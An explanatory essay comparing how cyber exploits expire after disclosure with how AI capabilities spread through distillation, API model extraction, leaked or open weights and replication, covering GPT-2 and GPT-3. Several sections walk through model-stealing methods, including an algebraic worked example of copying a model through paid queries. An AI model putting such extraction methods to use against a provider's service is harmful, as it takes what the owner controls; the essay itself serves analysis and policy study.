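# Why AI capabilities spread after disclosure while cyber exploits expire: distillation, imitation and open weights

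## Exploits that expire and models that can be copied

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw in someone else's software. An AI capability is something a trained model can do, such as writing a working program or translating a contract. Both can be stored as digital files that are easy to copy, and governments and companies keep both secret for the advantage they bring. Once an exploit is disclosed, the maker of the flawed software can repair the flaw, and the exploit then stops working on every machine whose owner installs the repair. There is no such repair against a model that writes good programs. After disclosure, the model still works for its owner, and other people may be able to copy it or build one like it.

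Strategists began with exploits that expire, studying them mostly in the 2010s and mostly for governments that had to decide when to use a stockpiled one. The copying of AI capabilities became a pressing issue in the 2020s, when it turned out that rivals could train models on the answers a company's own product gave, and when other companies published complete models for anyone to download. Over time, fewer people can use an exploit that expires, while a capability that can be copied spreads to more people. An agreement in which the parties declare what they possess has to account for this difference.

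### Flaws, exploits and patches

Every large program contains mistakes. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. Most bugs are only a nuisance, but some are vulnerabilities, which let someone make the software do what its owner did not intend. For example, a program might set aside memory for a name of 64 letters and never check the length. Someone who types a longer name overwrites whatever is stored next to it, and with enough care can place instructions there that the machine will run.

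That carefully built name is the exploit. Not every vulnerability can be exploited, since an outsider's input may never reach the faulty line. When a flaw is usable, an exploit can be developed fairly quickly. The median in Ablon and Bogart's sample was 22 days.

A patch is corrected code that the software's maker publishes and users install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know of, or an exploit for it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to work on a fix. Attackers can use old flaws against targets that neglect to install patches, but they prize zero-days because these work even against targets that install every patch on the day it appears.

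### From first use to the last patch

*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* argues, contrary to some writers, that a cyber weapon can remain useful after its first use because the victim's response takes several steps. The victim must notice the attack. Someone must then find the flaw behind it and analyse the attacker's code for signatures, the recognisable patterns by which security software can spot the same code elsewhere. Only then can anyone write a patch, and users still have to install it. Until they do, the attacker can keep using the exploit against other targets, and for a while even against the same one. Disguising the code lengthens this period because it slows both detection and analysis.

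When a researcher discloses the flaw to the maker, or a thief posts the exploit online, nobody has to detect an attack and trace it back to the flaw. The only steps left are writing the patch and installing it.

An exploit can also expire before it is used. A second researcher may find the same flaw and report it, or the maker may unknowingly remove the flaw while rewriting that part of the program. Ablon and Bogart liken an exploit removed in this second way to a zombie, since it works on old versions of the product but fails on the newest. They call flaws immortal when the maker has stopped maintaining the product, because no patch will ever come. Whether an exploit expires therefore also depends on whether someone keeps repairing the software. Where nobody does, even a leaked exploit can last. *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing* (Healey, 2023) reports that more than a million machines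 were still open to EternalBlue two years after the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks that relied on it.

### How long exploits last

The political scientist Max Smeets gives the standard statement of the perishability thesis in *A Matter of Time* (2018). He argues that cyber weapons differ from other weapons both in degree and in kind, because their power to do harm is temporary. How long that power lasts depends partly on the technology: which flaw the weapon exploits, how it gains access, and what its payload (the part that does the damage) is built to do. It also depends on the attacker and the defender, and a vigilant defender may cut a tool's useful life from years to days.

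Firm numbers are rare because the owners of zero-days do not publish lists of them. Ablon and Bogart obtained one such list from a group of vulnerability researchers, code-named BUSBY, many of whose products go to governments. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, after another 20 to 30 were removed as too sensitive. For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart tried to find a birth date, when BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, and a death date, when an outsider made the flaw public. Three analysts checked vulnerability databases, mailing lists and search engines for public disclosures, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw. Only 127 exploits had dates complete enough for survival analysis.

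Those 127 had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years from discovery. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart looked for features, such as the type of flaw or the platform, that would distinguish short-lived exploits from long-lived ones. They found none, but they acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to reveal any. Exploits from outside sellers lasted 1.4 years on average, much less than the rest.

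They also measured rediscovery and found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the stock in a typical year. The share was under 1 percent for 90-day intervals and 40 percent when the full fourteen years were treated as one interval.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on how the US government decides whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret, points out that Ablon and Bogart's sample is small and may not be typical. It adds that the study counts flaws that became public, while critics of government secrecy worry about an adversary who finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Ablon and Bogart concede this limitation. They had no data on rivals' stockpiles, and they call it a weak assumption that public bug-finders resemble secret ones. The 6.9-year figure therefore measures how long an exploit stays out of public view,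 and is weak evidence of how long its owner is the only one to have it.

Later work for the US Marine Corps found far shorter lifespans for vulnerabilities in most software. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, assembled 233 vulnerabilities and measured the time from the last major software update before a flaw's discovery to the release of its patch. The mean was 126 days for desktop software and 1,115 days for business infrastructure such as mail servers. Most of their cases came from a Google list of zero-days that attackers had used and defenders had detected, whereas Ablon and Bogart's exploits came from a private collection. The gap between months and years is what one would expect if use shortens an exploit's life, but the two studies define the start and end of a lifespan differently, so the comparison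 is suggestive at best.

Because exploits expire, maintaining a supply of them is a continuing expense. Tierney and colleagues simulated a programme that had to keep at least five cyber weapons working at all times, and estimated that it would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years. They used rough prices and assumed lifetimes. In the harshest scenarios, where a weapon lasted only as long as the gap between minor software updates, developing 100 weapons over the five years was not enough to keep five working.

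Smeets argued that the transience of cyber weapons favours great powers and means that military cyber programmes should be funded differently from conventional arms. In *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, Smeets (2018) adds that the burden is heaviest for a state that wants to hit military targets in several possible theatres, since it needs a separate capability for each and has to keep renewing them all. He also suggests that time pressure may help explain why states have used destructive cyber weapons so much less than spying tools.

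### When to spend an exploit

An exploit may stop working even if it is never used, and it is more likely to stop working if it is used, so its owner has to decide when to use it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) turned this decision into a short calculation in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They describe an exploit by two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that an exploit left unused now will still work in the next period, say a year later. Stealth, S, is the chance that an exploit used now will still work then.

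The stakes are what the owner could gain by using the exploit, and they vary from year to year, rising in a year of war and falling in a quiet one. The owner knows this year's stakes but only the odds for later years. A discount rate w reduces the value of future gains, so at w = 0.9 a gain next year is worth nine tenths of the same gain today. Since nobody can choose the stakes, the owner decides only on a threshold T, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it.

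Write q for the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G for the average stakes in the years when they do. With probability q the owner uses the exploit, gains G, and has a chance S of still owning something worth V next year. With probability 1 − q the owner waits, and has a chance P of still owning it. Hence:

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

Moving every term in V to the left and dividing gives the value of the exploit:

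V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The numerator is the average yearly gain from the exploit, and the denominator is the rate at which its value falls. In the denominator, 1 − wP is the loss from ageing and impatience, which occurs even if the owner never uses the exploit, and qw(P − S) is the extra loss from using it.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, so each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Suppose w = 0.9 and P = 0.9, and the exploit is noisy, with S = 0.1. If the owner waits for stakes of 4 or more, then q is one half and G is 5, so the numerator is 2.5. The denominator is (1 − 0.81) + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.55. The exploit is therefore worth 2.5 / 0.55, or 4.55. This table shows the results of the same calculation for every threshold, and for two stealthier exploits.

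| Use when stakes reach | Chance of use in a year | Average stakes at use | Value, S = 0.1 | Value, S = 0.5 | Value, S = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.85 | 6.36 | **18.42** |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4 | 4.22 | 6.80 | 17.54 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 4.48 | **6.98** | 15.79 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5 | **4.55** | 6.76 | 13.16 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.26 | 5.91 | 9.65 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 5.26 |

The noisy exploit is worth most if its owner waits until the stakes reach 4. The stealthiest one is worth four times as much, and its owner should use it every year, whatever the stakes. When S equals P, using an exploit is no more likely to end its life than waiting is, so the second part of the drain is zero and an owner who holds back loses that year's gain.

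Persistence, by contrast, favours waiting. An exploit that will probably stop working within a year should be used now, while a durable one can be saved for a better occasion. Rare but enormous stakes also favour waiting. If the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the noisy exploit should wait for one of the top two faces, whereas before any of the top three was enough.

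The RAND data suggest that P = 0.9 is realistic. An average life of 6.9 years, at a constant yearly risk, corresponds to a P of about 0.87, and a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent corresponds to about 0.94. Stealth (S) is harder to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks, which would make S fairly high for a careful attacker. They also cite a study in which about 30 percent of disclosed vulnerabilities still had no patch after a month.

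Both numbers can change. Axelrod and Iliev reason that a more active market in zero-days leads more people to search for them, which makes rediscovery more common and so lowers P. A lower P encourages owners to use their exploits sooner and reduces the price of each one. The RAND data end in March 2016, before people used language models to find bugs, and by the same reasoning exploit lifetimes should have become shorter since then.

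The case histories in the paper are illustrations more than tests, because their values for P and S are guesses made after the event. The best fit is Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It relied on four zero-days at once, which made it fragile. If the worm needed all four flaws and each had a 0.9 chance of surviving the year, the worm's own chance was only 0.66. It was also well hidden, and escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favor prompt use, and Stuxnet was apparently used promptly.

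An exploit expires when its target's weakness is removed, and the same can happen outside computing. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China, which then controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, stopped shipping them. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in rare-earth production elsewhere so that nobody could pressure them this way again. Axelrod and Iliev think China used a highly persistent resource too early and on too small a matter. China still had its mines, but it lost the other countries' dependence on them, just as the owner of an exploit still has the code after the flaw it targets is fixed.

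### What a trained model is, and how its abilities spread

Unlike an exploit, a trained model does not depend on a weakness in someone else's system. It is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, and the basic task is to predict the next fragment of a word. The finished model's abilities come from its weights, so anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further.

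A model's abilities can reach other people through its outputs. When a company sells access to a model, a customer can save a large number of questions and answers and use them to train a different model, without ever seeing the original model's weights. This is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. Researchers worked out the mathematics from 2015 onwards, but how much of a teacher's ability passes to a student this way has to be tested by experiment. A student may learn the teacher's style of answering without the skill behind it.

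Others can also obtain the weights themselves, either because the owner publishes them (open weights) or because someone steals them. In both cases the copy is exact and needs no further training, and the owner cannot recall it.

Capabilities spread most slowly through published methods. When a laboratory publishes a paper on how it built a model, others can try to replicate it with their own data and computers. This takes money and skilled people, and the result may fall short if the paper leaves out something important. Even a bare announcement helps competitors a little, because they learn that the goal is reachable and worth the expense.

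Copying a model by any of these routes leaves the original working. The teacher model performs exactly as well as before, and published weights still run on the publisher's own machines.

### Losing use and losing exclusivity

In Axelrod and Iliev's formula, such a model has P and S both close to 1, because neither use nor disclosure stops it from working. With the same die and discount rate, its value is 3.5 / 0.1, or 35, and the best policy is to use it at every opportunity. The arithmetic is right, but the result is odd because the formula assumes a single owner and bases a capability's value only on whether that owner can still use it.

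Disclosing an exploit ends its owner's use of it, whereas the owner of a disclosed AI capability can still use it but is no longer the only one who has it. To extend the example roughly, suppose that the first use of the model lets one rival copy it, and that from the next year on the rival's competition halves whatever the owner gains. The first year still brings 3.5 on average. Each later year brings 1.75, a stream worth 15.75 today, so the total is 19.25 where the formula gave 35. The owner loses almost half the model's value even though the model still works perfectly. Patience barely helps, since the best threshold, 2, raises the total only to 19.36.

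If the rival's copy wiped out all of the owner's later gains, the owner would be as badly off as if an exploit had been patched. The calculation would be the same as for an exploit with P = 1 and S = 0, so the owner should wait for stakes of 5 or more, and the model would be worth only 4.58.

A patch reduces the number of people who can use an exploit, to zero if everyone installs it, whereas copying a model increases the number who can use its capabilities. An account of AI capabilities therefore needs to track the number of holders as well as the value to the owner. Holders are the states, companies or people able to run the capability without anyone else's permission. A customer who pays for answers is not yet a holder, since the seller can close the customer's account, but becomes one by training a working student model on those answers.

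Two intelligence services may hold the same zero-day without knowing it, the possibility the RAND data could not measure. The second holder threatens the first one's use of the exploit because it can report the flaw or patch its own systems, and each additional user makes detection more likely. The number of holders of an AI model can grow without threatening existing holders' use of it in this way. A holder may give up the capability or lose the computers needed to run it, but no outside event takes it away from all holders at once.

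A model can also lose value when better ones appear, and it may have no buyers even though it still does everything it did on its first day. That is little reassurance to someone who cares about what people can do with it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and cyber defence, begins with the observation that new models regularly show skills that can serve harmful ends as well as productive ones. Unless defences improve, a skill sufficient for some harm remains sufficient after buyers have switched to newer models.

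A model that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits involves both kinds of secret. Each exploit it writes can expire, because the software's maker can patch the flaw. This can happen even if nobody uses the exploit, but is more likely once somebody does. The patch doesn't change the model, so the model and every copy of it can still look for other flaws.

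## 2015 to 2022: first results on distillation, extraction and replication

Researchers first copied trained models to make them more practical for their owners to run. A simple way to make almost any system more accurate is to train several models on the same data and average their predictions, but such an ensemble is slow and expensive to run for millions of users, so its owner would prefer one small model that answers almost as well. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) traces attempts to build such a model to work on "model compression" in 2006. The name "distillation" and the loss that later work builds on come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google.

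### What a teacher's probabilities carry

Hinton and colleagues suggested thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, a smaller network can learn the same mapping from a larger network's outputs. People tend to identify the knowledge with the model's weights, which makes it hard to see how it could move into a network of a different size.

A network that sorts pictures computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

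p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature leaves the order of the answers unchanged but brings their probabilities closer together.

In the paper's example, a good model shown a photograph of a BMW will hardly ever mistake it for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0.

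| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the training data | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Teacher at T = 5 | 69.6% | 21.0% | 9.4% |

The label gives only the right answer, while the teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW looks more like a truck than like a carrot. At a temperature of T = 1, the truck is about 55 times as likely as the carrot, but both probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. At T = 5, the difference between them is large enough for a student model to learn from.

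The student trains on a weighted sum of two terms:

L = −(1 − λ) T² Σ_i p_i log q_i − λ log r

Here p_i are the teacher's probabilities at the raised temperature, q_i are the student's at the same temperature, and r is the student's probability for the correct answer at T = 1. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The last term rewards the correct answer, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results when its weight λ was small. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the corrections from the soft probabilities by about that much.

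Suppose a student has logits of 10, 2 and 2, which give truck and carrot the same low probability. At T = 5 its probabilities are 71.2, 14.4 and 14.4 percent. Each training step moves a logit in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's, so the truck's logit goes up (14.4 is below 21.0) and the carrot's goes down (14.4 is above 9.4). Training on the label alone would lower both logits equally.

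The first tests used images of handwritten digits. A large network, with two layers of 1,200 units, made 67 errors on the test images. A network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when it trained only on labels, and 74 when it also trained to match the large network's probabilities at temperature T = 20. The large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and the small one gained most of the benefit of that training without using any shifted images itself.

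In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of the errors on threes occurred because one number in the network, which sets how readily it answers "3", was too low. After the researchers raised it, the student got all but 14 of the threes right, or 98.6 percent. They chose the correction by looking at test results, which inflates that figure. Still, one number cannot describe the shape of a 3, so the student must have learned the shape from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. The teacher gives some 2s and 8s a slightly higher probability of being a 3 than others.

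Distillation also worked on a speech recogniser similar to the one in Android phones. Ten models together correctly classified 61.1 percent of short stretches of sound, compared with 58.9 percent for one model. A single distilled model reached 60.8 percent, keeping more than four fifths of the gain.

Google owned both the teacher and the student in these experiments, so it had the teacher's full probabilities and the original training data. A rival usually has only the answers that the owner's product gives to customers.

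### Copying a model through a paid interface

By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller firm, BigML, were offering machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded data, the company trained a model on it, and users paid for predictions. Some services let the customer charge other people to use the model. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked whether someone who could only buy predictions could reconstruct the model. All four companies made this easier by returning precise confidence values, the same kind of probabilities that a student model learns from in distillation.

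For the simplest models the attack is school algebra. Suppose a lender's model turns two inputs, income x and debt y, into a probability of repayment p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ax + by + c

The three unknowns a, b and c define the whole model. A query with both inputs at zero returns 0.50, so c is 0. Setting income to 1 and debt to 0 returns 0.73, so a is 1. Setting income to 0 and debt to 1 returns 0.27, so b is −1. After three paid queries the buyer has an exact copy. Copying a model of this type with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data it was trained on.

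Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for such models and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on live services. Copying a digit recogniser on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries, and the copy matched it more than 99.9 percent of the time.

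The obvious defence, returning only the top answer and hiding the probabilities, makes a model harder to copy but does not prevent it, at least for models this small. The team could still copy several kinds of model, with agreement on more than 99 percent of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. With millions of unknowns, the equations become much harder to solve, and a copier generally has to train a student model on the answers instead.

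Whether such a student counts as a copy depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to avoid paying for a service cares about accuracy, meaning how often the copy is right. For slipping messages past a spam filter, what matters is fidelity, meaning how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. A copy can be as accurate as the original without always giving the same answers. If the original is right on 90 questions out of 100, and the copy is also right on 90 but misses a different ten, they agree on only 80.

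*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) tested attacks aimed at accuracy and attacks aimed at fidelity, meaning agreement with the original model. An attacker could cut the error rate of their own model by 10 percent by training it on the answers of a model with several million weights, trained on a billion images. The copy was never exact, because small random differences, even in how a graphics chip does its arithmetic, make two training runs produce different models. Solving directly for a network's weights gave a copy that agreed with the original on every test sample, but extending this method to larger networks remained an open problem. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which trained copies reached at most 93.4 percent fidelity, even though the attacker had all the training data and settings.

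For a capability to spread, a rival's model only has to be accurate. If it writes working programs, it has the capability, even if its bugs differ from the original's. The rival also doesn't have to copy every skill. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, describe distillation as a well-known, low-risk way for a company to catch up with a competitor, and consider it most threatening when the copier uses all its queries on one valuable skill such as mathematics or coding.

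### Rebuilding GPT-2

Rebuilding a model from its published description became a public issue in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI trained it in four sizes but at first released only the smallest, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-weight version in May, the 774-million one in August and the full 1.5-billion one in November.

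*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's account of those nine months. Under agreements with the company, four universities and institutes studied how to detect the model's text, how readily people believed it, how extremists might use the model and what biases it had. OpenAI staff also monitored online forums where they expected to see plans for misuse. They found discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no clear sharing of malicious code, and the people in the discussions showed little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring could not observe states or sophisticated criminal groups.

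Meanwhile, students had rebuilt the model. One at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. When OpenAI released the largest version, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could replicate the results.

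The delay gave researchers time to study the model. It is hard to tell whether it prevented any harm, since OpenAI saw so little misuse even of the versions it had released. A staged release also works only while the owner keeps control of the weights. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

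### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2, and students could not rebuild it. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, used case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models to trace how such models spread.

Within seven months of GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Meta was the first group to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed, with OPT-175B in May 2022, about two years after the original. The volunteer collective EleutherAI had tried and fallen short. Cottier was 85 percent confident that every publicly known model of this class in those two years came from a company with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, or from such a company working with universities or a state body.

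The obstacles to building very large language models differed between developers. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but seemed to lack the conviction that such models were worth building. For nearly everyone else, computing power was the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of experienced staff. Data cost little by comparison, and most of the ideas were public. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the followers more than anything else, including donated computing time and free software for training large models.

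Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI's final training run cost about $12 million in computing and Meta's about $1.7 million. Including trial and error, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million, with core teams of 25 and 11 people. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient. Skill and money could partly replace each other. Only the top three to seven laboratories could have managed a replication with about $2 million for computing, but with $10 million, about four people with two years' experience of training language models might have been enough.

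These numbers are one researcher's best guesses, often with wide margins. The study leaves out theft and leaks, which did not seem to have mattered by then. Its dates also show that public knowledge can lag months behind development. DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020 but, by Cottier's estimate, held back the paper for nine months after it could have been ready. During that time, an outsider counting the holders of a GPT-3-class model would have missed DeepMind, which had the best one.

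Once a model's weights were available, people who could not afford to train it could still obtain it. Meta gave OPT-175B to researchers who applied, and the BigScience collaboration let anyone download BLOOM, a model of similar size. Rethink Priorities estimates that hundreds to thousands of people then had the skill and money to run such a model on their own, whereas only about ten groups had built one.

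### What a published method leaves out

The need for experienced staff suggests that the papers did not contain everything a builder had to know. Sociologists call the missing part tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Learners pick it up through practice and from one another, as when learning to ride a bicycle, the standard example. In a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked how much tacit knowledge nuclear weapons require.

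They argued, against the common view, that nuclear weapons could be uninvented even though the physics is widely published. If building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, and nobody practises for two generations, that knowledge is lost when the people who had it die. Their successors would still have the documents but would have to repeat much of the original work.

The history gives this some support. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many working on practical matters such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Copying it took four years, slightly longer than building the original,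 and the head of the Soviet design team recalled that his people had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it needed five years, could not reproduce the design exactly, and filled gaps in the explosive with adhesive tape.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs could not replace judgement. A new designer took five years to become useful. One veteran tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and found he could not.

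Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Designers who opposed a ban on nuclear tests had a reason to stress skills that only testing could teach. Almost every country that copied the bomb also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so it is unclear how many of the years went into design. A group content with a crude bomb might need much less skill. Once one country has built a bomb, others also know that it can be done, and this knowledge spurred on the Soviet and French programmes. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi call lasting disarmament ultimately a political problem. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of lasting disarmament, alongside changes to materials, institutions and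 the meaning that states attach to the weapons.

The spread of GPT-3 resembles that of the atomic bomb in some ways. Computing power was scarce, as plutonium had been, and news that the model worked drew others in. But copies of the bomb took longer to develop than the original, while Meta rebuilt GPT-3 at about an eighth of the total computing cost and with fewer than half the people. This was partly because other groups had released free software for training across thousands of chips, which let newcomers use what earlier teams had learned by trial and error.

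Weights go further than software of this kind. Tacit knowledge is hard to pass on because it exists only in people, and nobody can copy a person's skill into a file. Nobody can put into words how a network tells a 3 from an 8 either, but that skill is stored in the weights, which are a file. A recipient can use it without understanding it or meeting the people who trained the model. The copy is also exact, whereas two bombs built to the same design differ in ways that their designers have to assess.

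Running a model from its weights still takes some skill, but not much. Rethink Priorities estimates that one very good computer science graduate who had taken a relevant course could get BLOOM running in three months, and could then generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 of computing. Having the weights doesn't teach the recipient how to train a better model, so a recipient who wants one has to learn how or hire people who know. If every laboratory stopped training models for two generations, that skill might well fade as MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, but the existing models would remain usable as long as somebody kept the files and a computer that could run them.

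### Whether the disclosure rules of computer security fit AI

If publication spreads capabilities this well, researchers have to decide what to publish, and in 2019 many of them looked to computer security for guidance. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics of the release also cited security practice. One of the Brown students argued that a delay of several months was hard to justify when security researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, questioned whether the comparison with computer security holds.

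The paper examines whether publishing research leads to more misuse or less, beginning with the attackers. Publication matters little to an attacker who would have found the same thing anyway, or to one who cannot apply it. It most helps those who can use the result but could not discover it, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what the researchers release. A new idea mostly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model, as happened with OPT and BLOOM.

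Publication can also help defenders, by warning them or giving them something to build on. Again, it adds little if they already knew. It also adds little unless an effective defence is possible and can reach the people at risk at a bearable cost. If a perfect fix reaches only a tenth of the people who need it, the other nine tenths are still exposed to attackers who now have instructions.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields on these points:

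| What someone discloses | Is there an effective fix? | How does it reach those at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Usually, within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up master keys | By hand, one building at a time |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against the bomb | There is nothing to distribute |
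| How to imitate a voice | Partly, by detection or new habits | Monitoring calls, or teaching everyone to distrust a familiar voice |

In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a master key attack on locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He had followed the norms of a field where fixes are cheap, but the locksmiths would have had to replace hardware worldwide.

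The paper argues that the weaknesses AI research exposes are often more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, because they are hard to patch. An AI system can take a person's place in a conversation, so the weakness is often an ordinary social habit. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people recognising one another by voice, a useful habit that no software update can remove. Warning the public about machine-written text can also do harm, because people who learn to distrust what they read may stop believing what is true.

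Shevlane and Dafoe see two difficulties with automatic detection, the defence that looks closest to a patch. Attackers can train their models or filter their output to get past a detector. A detector that works in the laboratory may also be too expensive or intrusive to use, since catching fake voices could mean listening to everyone's calls. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

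People who had built such models made the fullest case for publishing them. A team at the University of Washington created Grover, which writes fake news articles, to study the threat. They released the code, gave the larger weights to researchers who asked, and made them public several months later. They argued that malicious groups could easily build their own version, that defenders need to know the attack, and that secrecy gives poor protection. The model could also help detect fake articles. When the team discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to spot, but the detector improved again after training on many of those. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, made a similar argument when his company released its own language model.

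The GPT-2 episode partly supports this side, since OpenAI saw almost no misuse and outsiders rebuilt the model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe respond to the point about rebuilding by saying that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than whether someone else will publish. That is reasonable advice for a conference or a funder that can set rules for many people, but less useful to a single laboratory, which cannot stop two students at another university from rebuilding its model.

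Their framework also deliberately leaves out the benefits of openness to science and the economy, and they note that publication lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on. A result could therefore be worth publishing even if it makes misuse somewhat easier. The comparison with computer security also holds when an AI system attacks software. If researchers publish a better way of finding bugs, software makers can use it too and release a patch for each bug they find.

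## 2023 and 2024: training open models on ChatGPT's answers

Meta needed about two years and several million dollars to rebuild GPT-3. In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, university groups tried a much cheaper method. They trained a smaller model whose weights they already had on text that OpenAI's models had written. Within weeks they reported chatbots that scored close to OpenAI's models and had cost a few hundred dollars to make, though it took longer to work out what the chatbots had learned.

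### Making an imitation model

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has picked up a great deal but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developers continue the training on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good answer.

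Writing thousands of good answers by hand is slow and expensive, so the maker of an imitation model takes them from a rival's product. The first step is to choose prompts. They cover many subjects if the student is meant to copy the teacher in general, or one subject if the maker wants a single skill. The maker then collects the teacher's answers, either by paying for access or by gathering conversations that users have posted online. Finally, the maker fine-tunes a base model on the pairs, adjusting its weights to reduce this loss:

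L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th fragment of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to that fragment given the prompt and the answer so far. A fragment with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training concentrates on fragments where the student would have written something else.

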